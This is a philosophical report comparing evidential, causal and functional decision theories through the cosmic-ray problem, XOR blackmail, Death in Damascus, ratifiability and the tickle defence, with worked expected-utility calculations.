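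## Which correlations an agent should ignore

Eve loses $99 even though all her probabilities match the record of her choices, so any mistake she is making must be in how she uses those probabilities. Defenders of CDT say she should ignore any correlation that does not come from her act's influence. That advice works in the dilemma as Yudkowsky and Soares analyse it. Whether it always works depends on how she learns that a ray has struck her and on which event counts as her act.

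### The ray as a common cause

On the simplest reading, a ray leads to a check-up whatever the agent decided:

decision → act ← ray → check-up

The act determines which bill she gets, and the check-up costs her $1,000. The causal graph has no arrow from the act to the check-up. The ray influences both the act and the check-up, so it is a confounder, like the potassium deficiency that gives Cheryl both her appetite for bananas and her migraines.

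The strength of the confounding depends on Eve's self-credence q. She takes the $100 with probability q if no ray strikes, and with probability 1 − q if one does, because the ray reverses her decision. At q = 1/2 these probabilities are equal, so her act is no evidence about whether a ray struck. Near q = 0 they are close to 0 and 1 respectively, so taking the $100 is strong evidence of a ray.

CDT cuts both arrows into the act, so the ray keeps its original probability ε:

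E(U | do(takes $100)) = 100 − 1,000ε

E(U | do(takes $1)) = 1 − 1,000ε

Taking the $100 is better by $99 for every value of ε and q. At q = 1/2, EDT gives the same two values because there is no spurious correlation to remove.

Neal points out that if everyone in the smoking-lesion world wanted to smoke, the correlation there could come only from people's different decision rules. In Eve's case, the correlation comes from a physical fault and one agent's habits.

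### Cases missing from the record

Suppose Eve tried to correct for the ray using only her record. She would split the occasions into those with a ray and those without, find the average payoff from taking the $100 in each group, and weight each average by how common its group is. Nearly all the weight would fall on the group without a ray. But if she never decides to take the $100, that group contains no occasion on which she took it.

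Eve violates a condition that statisticians call positivity. *Regression and Causality* (2020) writes it as P(A = a | L = l) > 0, which means that each treatment *a* must have a nonzero probability in every group *l* that the confounders define. Eve's probability of taking the $100 when no ray strikes is q, so q must be above zero to meet the condition.

Even if q is positive, Eve's record may be too short to estimate the answer. In *Positivity*, Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) distinguish deterministic from stochastic positivity and connect the distinction to whether unlimited data would settle the answer and whether a given sample is enough to estimate it. If q is 0, Eve could repeat her choice forever without learning what the $100 is worth to an agent whom no ray has hit. If q is one in a million, a record of 1,000 choices would probably contain no relevant case, but a record of a billion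 would contain about 1,000.

*Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) also counts treatments that are merely too rare in some group as violations, and it presents a method that makes no prediction for such groups. EDT has no comparable safeguard. At q = 0, it values the $100 at −$900 based only on the ray cases. That figure correctly describes what happens when Eve takes the $100, but not what the bill would be worth to her on an ordinary day.

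She can get that number only from a causal model. *Regression and Causality* notes that a sufficiently flexible model may extrapolate to regions where data are sparse, and Eve wouldn't have to extrapolate far. She only needs to assume that a $100 bill is worth $100 with or without a ray, and that the hospital charges for rays rather than for bills. Carl, the CDT agent, makes these assumptions, and he and Eve could disagree about the $100 even if they had the same record.

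An agent would not need such assumptions if its own acts counted as experiments. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), which concerns AI agents that learn from the results of their actions, gives a condition for this: the agent's control signal must set the variable independently of the variable's usual causes and of noise. A ray violates this condition in only one of Eve's choices in a million. At q = 0, however, a ray violates it every time she takes the $100, so she has never run the experiment she needs.

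If q is above zero, a defender of EDT can have Eve compare the bills separately for each state of the ray. Without a ray she gets $100 or $1, and with one she gets −$900 or −$999, so taking the $100 leaves her $99 better off in both cases. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) calls this kind of approach sophisticated EDT, because it in effect holds the confounders fixed. It requires Eve to know which variables are confounders, which is causal knowledge. At q = 0 it also leaves two of the four payoffs undefined, because she never takes the $100 without a ray or the $1 with one.

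A defender might instead say that Eve should assign probability ε to a ray on the supposition that she takes the $100, but that isn't her conditional probability unless she really has q = 1/2. Vassend objects to the same move in the smoking case, because if followers of EDT may set the probability of cancer given smoking equal to its probability under do(smoking), they can copy any verdict of CDT, and the two theories no longer disagree.

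Vassend also argues that holding confounders fixed is not enough to reproduce causal reasoning. Suppose your computer usually works, and you know nothing about repairing computers. It seems clear that leaving it alone won't change its chance of working and that tinkering would lower that chance. Vassend argues that these claims can't both be true under EDT. Your overall probability that the computer will work is an average of the probabilities given each thing you might do, and an average can't equal one of those probabilities if all the others are lower.

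The argument works only if you give tinkering a nonzero probability. If you are certain to leave the computer alone, the overall probability that it works equals the probability given that you leave it alone, and the contradiction disappears. The argument also doesn't show that EDT recommends the wrong act. If the computer works 90% of the time when left alone and 50% after tinkering, and you give yourself a 10% chance of tinkering, your overall probability is 86%. Learning that you will leave it alone raises this to 90%, which is odd if leaving it alone has no influence, but EDT still recommends leaving it alone. Vassend objects to the reasoning behind this recommendation, whereas in Eve's case she ends up with the wrong bill.

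### When a mismatch leads to the check-up

In the 2017 dilemma, the agent pays only if she learns that a ray has made her do the opposite of what she otherwise would have done. She might learn this by noticing that she decided on one bill and is holding the other. The graph is then different:

ray → act ← decision

act → check-up ← decision

The ray now causes a check-up only by making the act differ from the decision. On this reading, CDT is no longer safe if the agent intervenes on the bodily act. The following calculation uses Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs but is original to this report.

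When Carl supposes do(takes $100), he cuts the arrows from the ray and from his decision. The decision comes before the act, so its probabilities stay as they were, and he still has probability 1 − q of having decided on the $1. If he did, he is now holding the wrong bill and will have to pay for a check-up. Similarly, do(takes $1) produces a mismatch with probability q. The values are therefore:

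E(U | do(takes $100)) = 100 − 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000q − 900

E(U | do(takes $1)) = 1 − 1,000q

The first is larger only if q is above 901/2,000, or about 0.45. This threshold doesn't depend on the flip probability, so the result is the same however rare rays are. EDT's values don't change, because a mismatch occurs exactly when a ray strikes. The table compares the two theories when ε is one in a million.

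| Self-credence q | CDT value of taking the $100 | CDT value of taking the $1 | CDT recommends | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$900 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −$899 | $0 | $1 | $100 |
| 0.3 | −$600 | −$299 | $1 | $100 |
| 0.5 | −$400 | −$499 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | $100 | −$999 | $100 | $100 |

For probabilities between about nine in a million and 0.45, EDT recommends the better bill and CDT the worse one. Carl now also has a self-confirming belief. If he expects to decide on the $1, he prefers to take it, which makes him more confident that he will decide on it.

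He mistakenly imagines his body acting against his decision, when it carries out his decisions 999,999 times in a million. He can avoid this by intervening on the decision instead of the action. A mismatch then has probability ε whichever bill he supposes he decides to take, so he prefers the $100. CDT allows him to treat decisions as his options, but the formula E(U | do(a)) doesn't require this.

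Soares and Fallenstein raise a more general version of this problem. A sufficiently detailed description of a machine contains transistors rather than a single node for its action, so someone has to choose where to intervene. They also imagine a machine that might overheat, where some actions take more computation than others. A graph that leaves out the transistors may also leave out the risk of overheating. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticizes decision theorists' tendency to use causal diagrams as heuristic devices rather than as formal mathematical objects. In Carl's case, moving the intervention from the act to the decision changes the recommendation for nearly half the possible values of q.

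FDT avoids the problem because Fiona intervenes on the output of her decision procedure. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes FDT as CDT with two changes: the agent chooses a decision rule rather than an action, and she uses a logical rather than a physical notion of causation. The first change would be enough here, since no one is predicting or copying her. The cosmic-ray problem is therefore a reason to evaluate something earlier than the bodily act, but not to adopt logical causation.

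### Blackmail and a red light

On either reading of the check-up, EDT errs only if the agent is nearly certain that she won't decide on the better bill. In the blackmail case, it errs even without that near-certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares call their version XOR blackmail, after a programmer's term for "exactly one of the two".

This version replaces the scandal with termites, which would cost the agent $1,000,000. The predictor asks for $1,000 by letter. As before, the predictor never errs and sends the letter only if there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse.

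| | An agent who would pay | An agent who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000,000 |
| No termites | Letter; loses $1,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

If 1% of houses have termites, agents who would pay lose $10,990 on average and agents who would refuse lose $10,000. Being willing to pay means that the letters go to sound houses instead of infested ones, but it doesn't prevent termites.

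Eve pays when she receives the letter, as the trading program did, unless her prior probability of paying is zero. In that case the value of paying is undefined. Any doubt that she will refuse therefore makes her pay, whereas in the cosmic-ray problem a little doubt about her own choice is enough for her to choose correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares, following the philosopher James Joyce, argue that EDT can't be the correct theory of rational choice if someone else has to identify the best act and convince the agent that she will take it.

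The predictor creates this correlation by choosing who gets a letter, so that among recipients, those who pay never have termites and those who refuse always do. There is no common cause, and before the letter arrives, Eve's willingness to pay is no evidence about whether she has termites. Positivity fails here as well, and Eve can't fix it by varying her behaviour, because she never gets a letter when she has termites and is going to pay.

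In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree that XOR blackmail counts against EDT, but they wanted a case without an exotic predictor. In their case, captors toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. They first show him a light in each of two rounds. Each light is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if heads; otherwise it is green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he would choose the same way each time he saw red. He sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

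If he doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he pays, he may be in the second round and seeing red only because he paid in the first. For someone who pays, tails produces a red light with probability 0.9 in the first round and 0.99 in the second, while heads produces one with probability 0.1 and 0.19, so his probability of torture is 1.89/2.18, or about 0.867. EDT therefore recommends paying, since he cares far more about torture than about a dollar. Paying makes red lights more common, so each one is weaker evidence of torture, but payers are tortured exactly as often as everyone else.

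Some philosophers deny that John's uncertainty about the round should affect his beliefs about the coin in this way. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this objection by having a second coin make one round's light bright and the other's dim, so that no two of his experiences are the same. The 0.867 figure is for this version. They also offer a version with twins for readers who object to the memory loss. They concede that the verdict would probably change if EDT also required an act to look best supposing the agent had finally decided on it.

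One-boxers in Newcomb's problem often point out that they end up richer than two-boxers. EDT's defenders can't make a similar argument for John, or for Eve in either of her dilemmas. Unlike Eve's problem with cosmic rays, John's doesn't depend on a strange belief about which option he will choose. It does assume he is certain that he would choose consistently, though Isaacs and Levinstein say the case still works if he is less than certain.

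### Too many correlations and too few

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that EDT agents preserve too many correlations when they imagine an act, and that CDT agents preserve too few. Eve keeps the links between the $100 and the ray and between paying and the absence of termites, though neither the ray nor the termites depends on her choice. Carl refuses to pay the blackmailer, but if he has termites, his reasoning implies that a predictor who never errs would have erred. He imagines that had he paid, he would still have received the letter and still have had termites. Fiona imagines that if she were going to pay, the predictor would have sent no letter. She keeps the correlation between her procedure and the prediction and drops the one with the termites.

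Carl's habit does him more harm in their version of Death in Damascus. Death predicts perfectly which city Carl will be in tomorrow and goes there to kill him. Staying in Damascus is free, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, and survival would be worth $1,000,000. Carl knows that Death will meet him wherever he goes, but when he compares the two cities, he treats Death's location as independent of his own choice. He therefore values his options as if he had at least an even chance of surviving, and he turns down an offer to buy, for $1, a truly random coin that would give him an even chance.

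*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares the theories by how much each changes the agent's picture of the world to accommodate an act. EDT makes large changes, CDT makes minimal ones, and FDT falls in between. This middle position doesn't by itself make FDT correct, so it still needs a principled way to decide which correlations to preserve. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an agent should preserve a correlation between her act and another event if that event depends on the output of her decision procedure.

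William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that no sharp line separates predictions from statistical regularities. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two, and that the predictor goes by nationality. She isn't running or modelling anyone's decision procedure, so functional decision theory (FDT) apparently recommends taking both boxes, although one-boxers do better on average. MacAskill also imagines a lesion-like process that gradually grows more complicated until it amounts to a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would have to reverse FDT's recommendation.

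A cosmic ray is too unlike a predictor for this objection to threaten FDT's verdict about it. Another of MacAskill's objections comes closer to doing so. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Whether it computes the same sums as ours depends on what the sign means where it is used, and he thinks no further fact about the machine settles the matter. If he is right, there may also be no further fact about whether a machine with a flipped bit departed from its procedure or correctly followed a more complicated one that included the flip.

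In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that FDT picks out the right correlations even when it is clear who is running which procedure. He describes a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable, and who has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might well never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, even though he already exists. Schwarz thinks FDT preserves too many correlations in this case.

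Schwarz also objects that Fiona has to suppose that a fixed function has an output other than its actual one, which is mathematically impossible. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, and nobody has a good model of how to reason from such a supposition without letting everything follow. He asks why she doesn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a given option, which is possible. That would be enough to solve the cosmic-ray problem, because an agent who supposes that she is the kind who decides on the $100 doesn't need a ray to explain why she takes it.

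### When the past settles the act

So far, the case for ignoring the ray has rested on the fact that Eve doesn't influence it. Kment argues in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that this isn't always a sufficient reason. He discusses a bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. You are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. Let P be the proposition that they determine that you will not raise your arm. Raising it wins you $10 if P is true and loses you $1 if P is false. Not raising it wins you $1 if P is true and loses you $10 if P is false.

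You have no influence over the past or the laws, so CDT treats P as fixed and recommends raising your arm, which pays $9 more whether P is true or false. But if you raise it, P is false and you lose $1, and if you don't, P is true and you win $1. You could win the $10 prize only by raising your arm while P is true, which cannot happen. Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should keep your arm down.

On Kment's theory, you should hold fixed the facts that your decision doesn't influence, and evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with them. If you are certain that those facts determine your act, this gives the same values as EDT. If you are certain that they leave every option open, it gives the same values as CDT. If you are unsure, the value of an option is a weighted average of the two.

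In the version where any ray leads to a check-up, Kment's theory surprisingly makes the right choice for Eve depend on whether she thinks both decisions are open. Suppose she is certain that facts outside her influence determine her act and lead her to decide on the $1. Taking the $100 is then compatible with those facts only if a ray strikes, so the $100 is worth −$900 to her and the theory, like EDT, recommends the $1. But if she thinks both decisions are open, even if deciding on the $100 has only a one-in-a-billion chance, the $100 is worth about $100 and she should take it.

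Kment considers a similar jump in Newcomb's problem. Suppose you think that the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time. While you believe that the past leaves your choice even slightly open, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. Once you are certain that the past settles your choice, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. He replies that the jump is less strange than it looks, because your probability that the box is full, given that one-boxing is compatible with the past, jumps in the same way.

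The jump matters for Eve only if she is almost certain that facts outside her influence determine her act. Let d be her probability that they do, and suppose again that if they do, she decides on the $1. Taking the $100 is compatible with the facts if her act is undetermined (probability 1 − d), or if it is determined and a ray strikes (probability dε). She should therefore give the second possibility a weight of dε / (dε + 1 − d). As before, she prefers the $1 only if this weight exceeds 0.099, which requires 1 − d to be less than about 9.1ε. If ε is one in a million, she must be more than 99.999% sure that her act is determined.

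A human agent could hardly be so sure, but the program in Soares and Fallenstein's example might be, because it is deterministic and may have an accurate description of itself. If it knows that it will decide on the worse option, Kment's theory endorses that decision. Critics of EDT can treat this as a counterexample to Kment's theory as well. He could answer that, given the facts the program doesn't influence, there is no possible situation in which it takes the better option undamaged.

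## Replies from self-knowledge and from what counts as an option

To apply EDT, Eve needs a list of options, information to condition on, and utilities. A defender of EDT can keep the rule but dispute the options or the information that Yudkowsky and Soares assume. "Taking the $100" may be the wrong description of what Eve chooses, or she may know something about herself that their analysis leaves out.

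### Choosing between decisions

Suppose Eve's options are deciding on the $100 and deciding on the $1, and what her hand then does is an outcome, like the check-up. If a ray has the same probability ε whatever she decides, the calculation is the same as in *Decisions are not about changing the world*. Deciding on the $100 is worth 100 − 1,099ε, and deciding on the $1 is worth 1 − 901ε. These are conditional expected utilities, so EDT itself now recommends the $100 whenever ε is below one half.

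Eve's self-credence q has dropped out of the calculation, so an agent who gives herself one chance in a billion of deciding on the $100 gets the same values as one who gives herself an even chance. But if q = 0, deciding on the $100 has probability zero and its value is undefined. A ray that affects only her hand doesn't change this, because it can make her take the $100 but not decide on it.

The post's author later defended this approach in a LessWrong discussion. Another participant thought it was correct to ignore the $1,000 check-up but asked for a justification. The author replied that the agent runs the same small risk of a check-up whichever bill she tries to take. The participant then asked what general rule allowed the author to remove the cost, and what would happen if the hospital charged $999 after one choice and $1,000 after the other. The participant added that removing the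 $1,000 also removed the challenging part of the problem.

The calculation doesn't need a special rule. Without the check-up, deciding to take the $100 is worth 100 − 99ε and deciding to take the $1 is worth 1 + 99ε. The difference is 99 − 198ε, the same as with it. If the hospital charged $1,000 when a ray reversed a decision to take the $100 and $999 when it reversed a decision to take the $1, the difference would be 99 − 199ε. Deciding to take the $100 would still be better for any ε below about 0.497.

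The author does need to assume that a ray is equally likely given either decision. The author granted that if rays struck only people who take the $100, the cost would belong in the calculation. The participant still had a point, because Yudkowsky and Soares had posed a problem about acts, and the author had replaced it with one about decisions without arguing that decisions are the right things to compare.

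### Why an act can be the wrong option

Philosophers developed such arguments independently of the cosmic-ray problem. In 2012 Brian Hedden proposed that an agent's options are the decisions she is able to make. Koon (2020) explains this view and argues against it in *Options Must Be External*. In one of Hedden's examples, a hiker named Jane comes to a raging creek and doubts that she can ford it. If "fording the creek" means getting across, its expected utility is an average over only the outcomes in which she gets across, so the chance that she tries and fails has no weight. The expected utility of deciding to ford the creek includes that chance.

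In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) describes a case closer to Eve's. Someone will reward you for closing your eyes unintentionally and punish you for closing them on purpose. You can't make yourself close them unintentionally, so you sensibly decide to keep them open. If they close anyway, it will most likely be by accident, so "closing my eyes" has a high expected utility. Both EDT and CDT would recommend it if it were one of your options.

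This is Eve's problem with the payoffs reversed. In both cases, if the agent performs the act, it is probably by accident, and an accidental act has a different payoff from a deliberate one. You overvalue closing your eyes because the accident earns a reward, and Eve undervalues the $100 because the accident costs her $1,000. Schwarz's case gives EDT's defenders the argument that the LessWrong post lacked, which is that followers of CDT also have a reason not to treat a bare bodily act as an option. Changing the options is therefore not an exception made only for EDT.

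A defender could instead describe the option as "taking the $100 on purpose". For any q above zero, this is worth $100, since nobody who takes the $100 on purpose has had her decision reversed. But this description has the same fault as "fording the creek", because it leaves out failed attempts. If rays reversed 90% of decisions, taking the $100 on purpose would still be worth $100, and taking the $1 on purpose $1. But Eve should then decide on the $1, because that decision would be worth about −$810, while deciding on the $100 would be worth about −$889.

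Schwarz discusses another suggestion, from Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its classic statement. When we choose, we often can't be certain what we will end up doing, so Jeffrey represented an option as a set of probabilities for the things we might do. Deciding on the $100 would then mean giving probability 1 − ε to taking the $100 and ε to taking the $1. This doesn't help Eve if she keeps the old value of each act. At q = 0 she values taking the $100 at −$900, so the new option is still worth about −$900. Whether she needs a check-up depends on whether her act matches her decision, so the probabilities have to distinguish taking the $100 on purpose from taking it because of a ray. Schwarz recognises this general requirement but thinks it is hard to say where an agent would get such probabilities.

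Schwarz's own model starts from a robot that sends commands to its motors. The robot might assign a probability of 0.8 to moving left after a certain command and 0.2 to staying where it is, because the floor may be slippery or a glass wall may be in the way. Schwarz represents each command by a special element in the robot's probability function. This element doesn't describe any movement, and the robot learns from experience which movements tend to follow the command. He suggests understanding human choices in the same way, with a decision in place of the motor command.

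In this model, a robot in Eve's position would learn from experience that sending the command for the $100 almost always gets it the $100. If it had never sent that command, its designers would have to supply the probability that the command works. So even the most developed version of the reply is incomplete when q = 0.

Koon doubts that decisions have any special status. Hedden wanted an agent's options to depend only on her mind, so that she could know what they were. Koon imagines a gambler who can decide to invest his savings, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel will interfere with his brain if he is about to decide on the woodchipper. The angel removes one of his options without changing anything in his mind, and we can still criticise him for buying the tickets.

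Koon also has a more general argument. Any agent, at any moment, could have a duplicate in the same mental state who is about to die and can't carry out any choice. So if options depended only on mental states, and people had only the options they could carry out, nobody would ever have any options.

Koon concludes that options can include bodily movements. In his account, an option specifies how the agent will use every muscle and mental faculty she controls. Such an option could include both deciding on the $100 and taking it, so his account doesn't necessarily bring back Eve's mistake. But it does undermine the hope that outside events can't affect a decision as they can a hand movement.

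### When the ray corrupts the decision

In the 2014 version of the problem, the ray has damaged the agent itself, so Soares and Fallenstein suppose that the agent would pay to be reset. Treating decisions as options doesn't help this agent.

To see why, keep the 2017 payoffs but let the ray reverse the agent's decision instead of her act. Let q now be the probability that she would decide on the $100 without interference, and suppose repairing the damage costs $1,000. Deciding on the $100 is exactly as strong a sign of a ray as taking it was when the ray reversed the act. Deciding on the $100 is therefore worth −$900 at q = 0, and EDT again errs when q is below about 9.1ε.

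A defender might look for something earlier than a decision, such as trying. In *Trying without fail*, Holguín and Lederman (2024) argue that anyone who tries to try to do something does try to do it, and that anyone who tries to do something also tries to try to do it. If they are right, a ray can't cause one without the other. But it could still cause both, and trying to take the $100 would then be evidence of a ray.

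Schwarz considers a demon that acts like such a ray. When it notices that you are about to decide to turn left, it makes you decide to turn right, and vice versa. If you have good reason to turn left, you will therefore decide to turn right, which has the lower expected utility. Schwarz is inclined to set such cases aside and restrict decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions. He worries that he might also have to exclude agents who merely suspect that they can't make some decision.

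If EDT's defenders adopt this restriction, they can say that the 2014 case isn't a genuine decision problem. But any physical computer has some chance of a fault that changes its decisions, so a strict version of the restriction would exclude every computer with accurate beliefs about itself. That is a serious drawback, because Soares and Fallenstein wanted a standard for such machines.

### Knowing that no ray has struck

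The tickle defence adds to what the agent knows without changing her options. It is named after the craving, or "tickle", that a smoker with the lesion would notice. Its best-known defender, Ellery Eells, assumed that a common cause affects a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she already knows what she believes and wants, her choice gives her no further evidence about the common cause. The metatickle defence is the version that relies on this self-knowledge rather than on a felt craving. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) attributes one-boxing in Newcomb's problem to the "naïve evidentialist".

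The defence works well for Cheryl, whose potassium deficiency makes her crave bananas and gives her migraines. If she knows she is deficient, eating a banana is worth −17 and abstaining −18. If she knows she isn't, the values are −1 and −2. Under EDT, she should therefore eat the banana in both cases.

Suppose Eve knows that no ray has struck and that none will. Given this knowledge, taking the $100 is worth $100 and taking the $1 is worth $1. This holds for any q above zero, because she needs only some chance of taking the $100 without a ray. With q at one in a billion and ε at one in a million, she would value taking the $100 at about −$899 without this knowledge and at $100 with it.

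The defence fails at q = 0. If Eve is certain that she won't decide on the $100 and that no ray will interfere, her probability of taking it is zero, so the value of taking it is undefined. She is then back in the simpler choice between $1 and $100, where she takes the $1 because she is certain that she will.

She also can't rule out a ray that strikes after she has finished deliberating. Suppose a fraction m of rays would escape her notice because they strike late or damage her ability to notice them. When she finds nothing wrong, her probability of a ray falls from ε to about mε, and EDT errs only if q is below about 9.1mε. If she would miss one ray in 1,000 and ε is one in a million, that limit is about nine in a billion. Checking herself makes the error much less likely, but a program certain that it will decide on the $1 still errs.

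Eells's assumption about the common cause is the weak point here. The lesion gives people a desire to smoke, which they can notice, but a ray can move Eve's hand without giving her any desire. If the ray damages her reasoning instead, she may judge poorly whether it has struck.

Better self-knowledge can even make Eve choose worse. In the smoking case, a woman who knows her own beliefs and desires already has the information that her act would have given her. But if Eve knows her own beliefs and desires, she may be able to predict her decision, which moves q towards 0 or 1. If she is unsure of her own mind, she might put q at one in 100 and take the $100. But if she knew she was about to decide on the $1, only a ray could explain her taking the $100.

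For the same reason, letting her reconsider may not help. Soares and Fallenstein describe attempts to repair EDT by telling the agent, partway through her deliberation, what she would have done without a chance to reconsider. Suppose Eve learns that she would have decided on the $1. If she is certain that she will stick to that decision, she values the $100 at −$900 and takes the $1. Soares and Fallenstein list Eells's proposal among these repairs, which they call "largely unsuccessful".

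The tickle defence helps in the cosmic-ray problem if the agent knows that no ray will interfere and has any doubt at all about what she will decide. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the defence doesn't help with their replacements for the smoking lesion is therefore too strong for this case.

### Decisions that hold up once made

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey added a test to EDT. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that the agent has finally decided on it. In symbols, with D(a) for the final decision to do *a*, the act *a* is ratifiable if, for every alternative *b*,

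E(U | a and D(a)) ≥ E(U | b and D(a))

The right-hand side is defined only if the agent might decide on one act and then perform another. The test therefore depends on this possibility, and a cosmic ray is one way it could happen.

Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem foresees the agent's decision and that a last-minute slip wouldn't change the prediction. If her final decision is to take one box, doing so is worth $990,000, but taking both by accident is worth $991,000. If her final decision is to take both, doing so is worth $11,000, and taking only one by accident is worth $10,000. So only taking both boxes is ratifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the ratifiability test can also make EDT recommend smoking in the lesion case.

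For Eve, however, a slip has a downside. If only a ray can make her depart from her decision, and she always finds out, the values are as follows.

| Final decision | Value of taking the $100 | Value of taking the $1 | Is the chosen act ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | −$999 | Yes |
| $1 | −$900 | $1 | Yes |

Both acts pass, so the test doesn't exclude the worse one. Once Eve has decided on the $1, she is right to hope that her hand won't take the $100, because that would mean a trip to the hospital. The test excludes only decisions she would want to depart from, and she can be content to carry out a mistaken one. At q = 0 the first row is undefined, because she gives zero probability to deciding on the $100, and the $1 is then the only act that can pass.

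Changing the cost of the check-up doesn't make the ratifiability test more useful. If the check-up costs C dollars, taking the $100 after deciding on the $1 is worth 100 − C dollars, so the $1 is ratifiable if C is at least 99. When C is below 99, the test excludes the $1, but EDT would never have recommended it anyway.

The test does better in the version where the ray corrupts the decision. Suppose the agent's hand also slips occasionally for harmless reasons. If she has decided on the $1, she has little reason to think she is damaged, and a slip that got her the $100 would probably be harmless. The $100 would be worth nearly its full amount, so the $1 isn't ratifiable. If she has decided on the $100, she may well be damaged, but the repair will cost the same whichever bill she ends up with. Taking the $100 is then better by $99, which makes it the only ratifiable act.

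This holds even if only a ray could have made her decide on the $100. At q = 0, after she has decided on the $100, taking it is worth −$900 and taking the $1 is worth −$999. So the test and treating decisions as options each solve the version that the other doesn't. But the test works only if harmless slips are common. If she has decided on the $1 and more than 9.9% of the slips that would get her the $100 are due to rays, the $1 passes the test again.

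The result for the termite blackmail also depends on whether the predictor foresees slips. Suppose that the agent, Eve, has received the letter and finally decided to refuse. If the predictor foresees her acts, including slips, then paying by accident would mean that she has no termites and loses only $1,000, so refusing isn't ratifiable, but paying is. If the predictor foresees only her decision, then after deciding to pay she knows that there are no termites, and refusing by accident would save her $1,000, so only refusing is ratifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares say that ratification can't save Eve from the blackmailer, and this is true if the predictor foresees what she actually does.

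### Choosing the best ratifiable act

Since both of Eve's acts are ratifiable, a defender of EDT might add that she should choose the better one. This does not help if she compares them by their ordinary conditional expected utilities. At q = 0, taking the $1 is then worth $1 and taking the $100 is worth −$900, so she still takes the $1.

She could instead value each act on the supposition that she has decided on it. Taking the $100 is then worth $100 and taking the $1 is worth $1, as long as q is above zero. Comparing these values gives the right answer, but it doesn't need the ratifiability test, which has excluded nothing.

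In Newcomb's problem, the comparison favours one-boxing, with an expected $990,000 against $11,000, but the test excludes one-boxing before the agent makes the comparison. A defender therefore has to explain why the agent should ignore the better news in one case and follow it in the other. Anyone who adopted EDT because it recommends one-boxing would also lose that recommendation.

The comparison has a reasonable motive. An agent who could settle on either of two stable decisions would prefer the one that leaves her richer, and *FixDT* has her choose among self-confirming beliefs in the same way. But if Eve reasons this way, she is choosing what to believe about her own decision, which goes beyond EDT.

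In other cases no act is ratifiable. Suppose that Death goes to whichever city the agent decides on, and that she could still end up in the other one by accident. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, if she has decided to stay in Damascus, staying is worth nothing and accidentally fleeing is worth $999,000. If she has decided to flee, fleeing is worth −$1,000 and accidentally staying is worth $1,000,000. Neither act is ratifiable, so she can't follow the rule "choose the best ratifiable act".

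*Egan and Agents* proposes a different addition to EDT and gives a clearer reason for it. The agent looks for a feature of her situation that matters to her and correlates with her acts but doesn't causally depend on them, and she supposes that this feature is already settled. To compare two acts under EDT, she has to treat both as good evidence about the feature, although she will perform only one of them. For example, if no ray has struck Eve, imagining that she takes the $100 wrongly suggests to her that one has. When the agent can foresee that EDT will mislead her this way, she should replace her conditional probabilities with "fictive" ones that are the same for every act.

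If Eve gives a ray the same fictive probability whichever bill she takes, the $100 is better by $99, as it is for Carl when he cuts the arrow from the ray. This works even at q = 0, because she stipulates the probabilities rather than deriving them from how often she takes each bill. But she can stipulate them only if she already knows that taking the $100 doesn't cause a ray to strike, and part of EDT's appeal was that she could choose without knowing anything about causes.

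## Whether an agent should have probabilities for her own choice

Eve takes the worse bill only if q, her probability of deciding on the $100, is already close to zero. A defender of EDT can therefore question this probability instead of the theory. Perhaps no rational agent would be that sure she would take the worse bill. Some philosophers go further and hold that an agent who is still making up her mind has no probability for her choice.

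### When the agent is certain

If an agent is certain what she will do, nothing else she believes can change her choice under EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares, who credit Wolfgang Spohn with the point, write that given extreme priors "Eve can be made to do anything". In Newcomb's problem, if Eve is certain that she will take one box, taking both has probability zero, so EDT doesn't consider it and she takes one. If she is certain that she will take both, she does. In each case her prediction about herself is correct, and she would choose the same way whatever the boxes held and however bad the predictor was.

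Two repairs to EDT, the metatickle defence and the ratifiability test, both lead Eve to take two boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that each works by pushing her prior probability of one-boxing to zero. If so, the repairs leave her only one option instead of giving her a better way to compare her options.

*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, by Jessica Taylor, describes a similar problem for a program that must choose between $5 and $10. People at MIRI often discuss it as the five-and-ten problem. The program's universe is deterministic, and its model of the world gives taking the $5 a probability of 100%. Conditioning on taking the $10 then produces "complete garbage", which may be a low number, depending on the program's other details. If the number is low, the program takes the $5, as its model predicted.

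Nothing in the set-up favours the $5. The program could equally be certain that it will take the $10 and expect a bad outcome from taking the $5, and it would then take the $10. So the program, like Eve, has two self-confirming beliefs, or fixed points, and one earns it twice as much as the other.

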